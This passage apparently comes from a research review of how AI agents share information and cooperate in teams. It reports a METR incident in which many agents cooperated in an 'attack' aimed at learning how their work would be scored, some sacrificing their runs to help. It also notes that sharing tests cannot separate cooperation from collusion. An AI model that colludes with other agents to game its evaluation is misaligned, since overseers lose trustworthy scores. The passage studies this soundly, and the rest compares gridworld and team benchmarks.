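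Nobody had told these agents to help one another, but in most cases they shared their findings even when doing so had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing. Many agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of success but would give the rest of the group useful information. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated to end its run early for this purpose, but agreed after others urged it to, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

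The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because several of the volunteers believed they had already failed and had little to lose. The agents also had a common interest, since most of them were stuck and wanted the same kind of information about how their work would be scored. METR had a language model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scoring and 21 with a wish to help others, though METR didn't check these labels in detail.

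Researchers don't yet know why the agents were so generous. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI believes training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent played an important part, because it made them more willing to defer to other agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether models act out of consideration for one another, and found behaviour consistent with this in all five models. They say it is unclear whether such consideration drove the cooperation in the July incident.

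In the company game, o3 was instructed to cooperate but bargained over facts it could have shared freely, whereas the agents here shared facts without any such instruction. The models and circumstances were too different for a fair comparison, but the contrast makes it hard to claim that language models generally tend to share or withhold information. A test of information sharing also can't distinguish helpful cooperation from collusion, so agents like the ones in this incident would probably score very well on it.

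### Which small-world findings carry over?

Dividing facts among a team also hurts performance in *TeamGym* and in Anthropic's group decisions, so the effect isn't limited to tests with mazes and bombs. Poor information-seeking recurs in the workplace scenarios, as does the gap between knowing something and acting on it. Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that agreement isn't proof, but doesn't act on this unless prompted.

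Other findings carry over less well. In the maze, the strongest models performed almost equally well alone and in pairs, but in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the gap between a single agent and a team showed no clear trend with model strength. Sending a partner the whole map worked well in the maze, but it is a mistake when some facts are secret, when the partner is also a rival, or when the message makes the important information hard to find.

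Some features of the gridworlds have no counterpart in any of these studies. In SymmToM, an agent has to walk within earshot of the right listener, and bystanders learn something from seeing who stands next to whom, whereas agents in an office simulation pick a channel. Outdated knowledge does occur in *CalBench*, where meetings can move after an assistant has learned about them, but none of its five main scores separates the resulting errors from other mistakes.

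None of these studies tests whether a model's score in a gridworld predicts how well it works in a team. That would require running the same models on both kinds of task and checking whether gridworld scores still predict teamwork after controlling for how well each model does alone. Without that control, a correlation might show only that stronger models do better at both.
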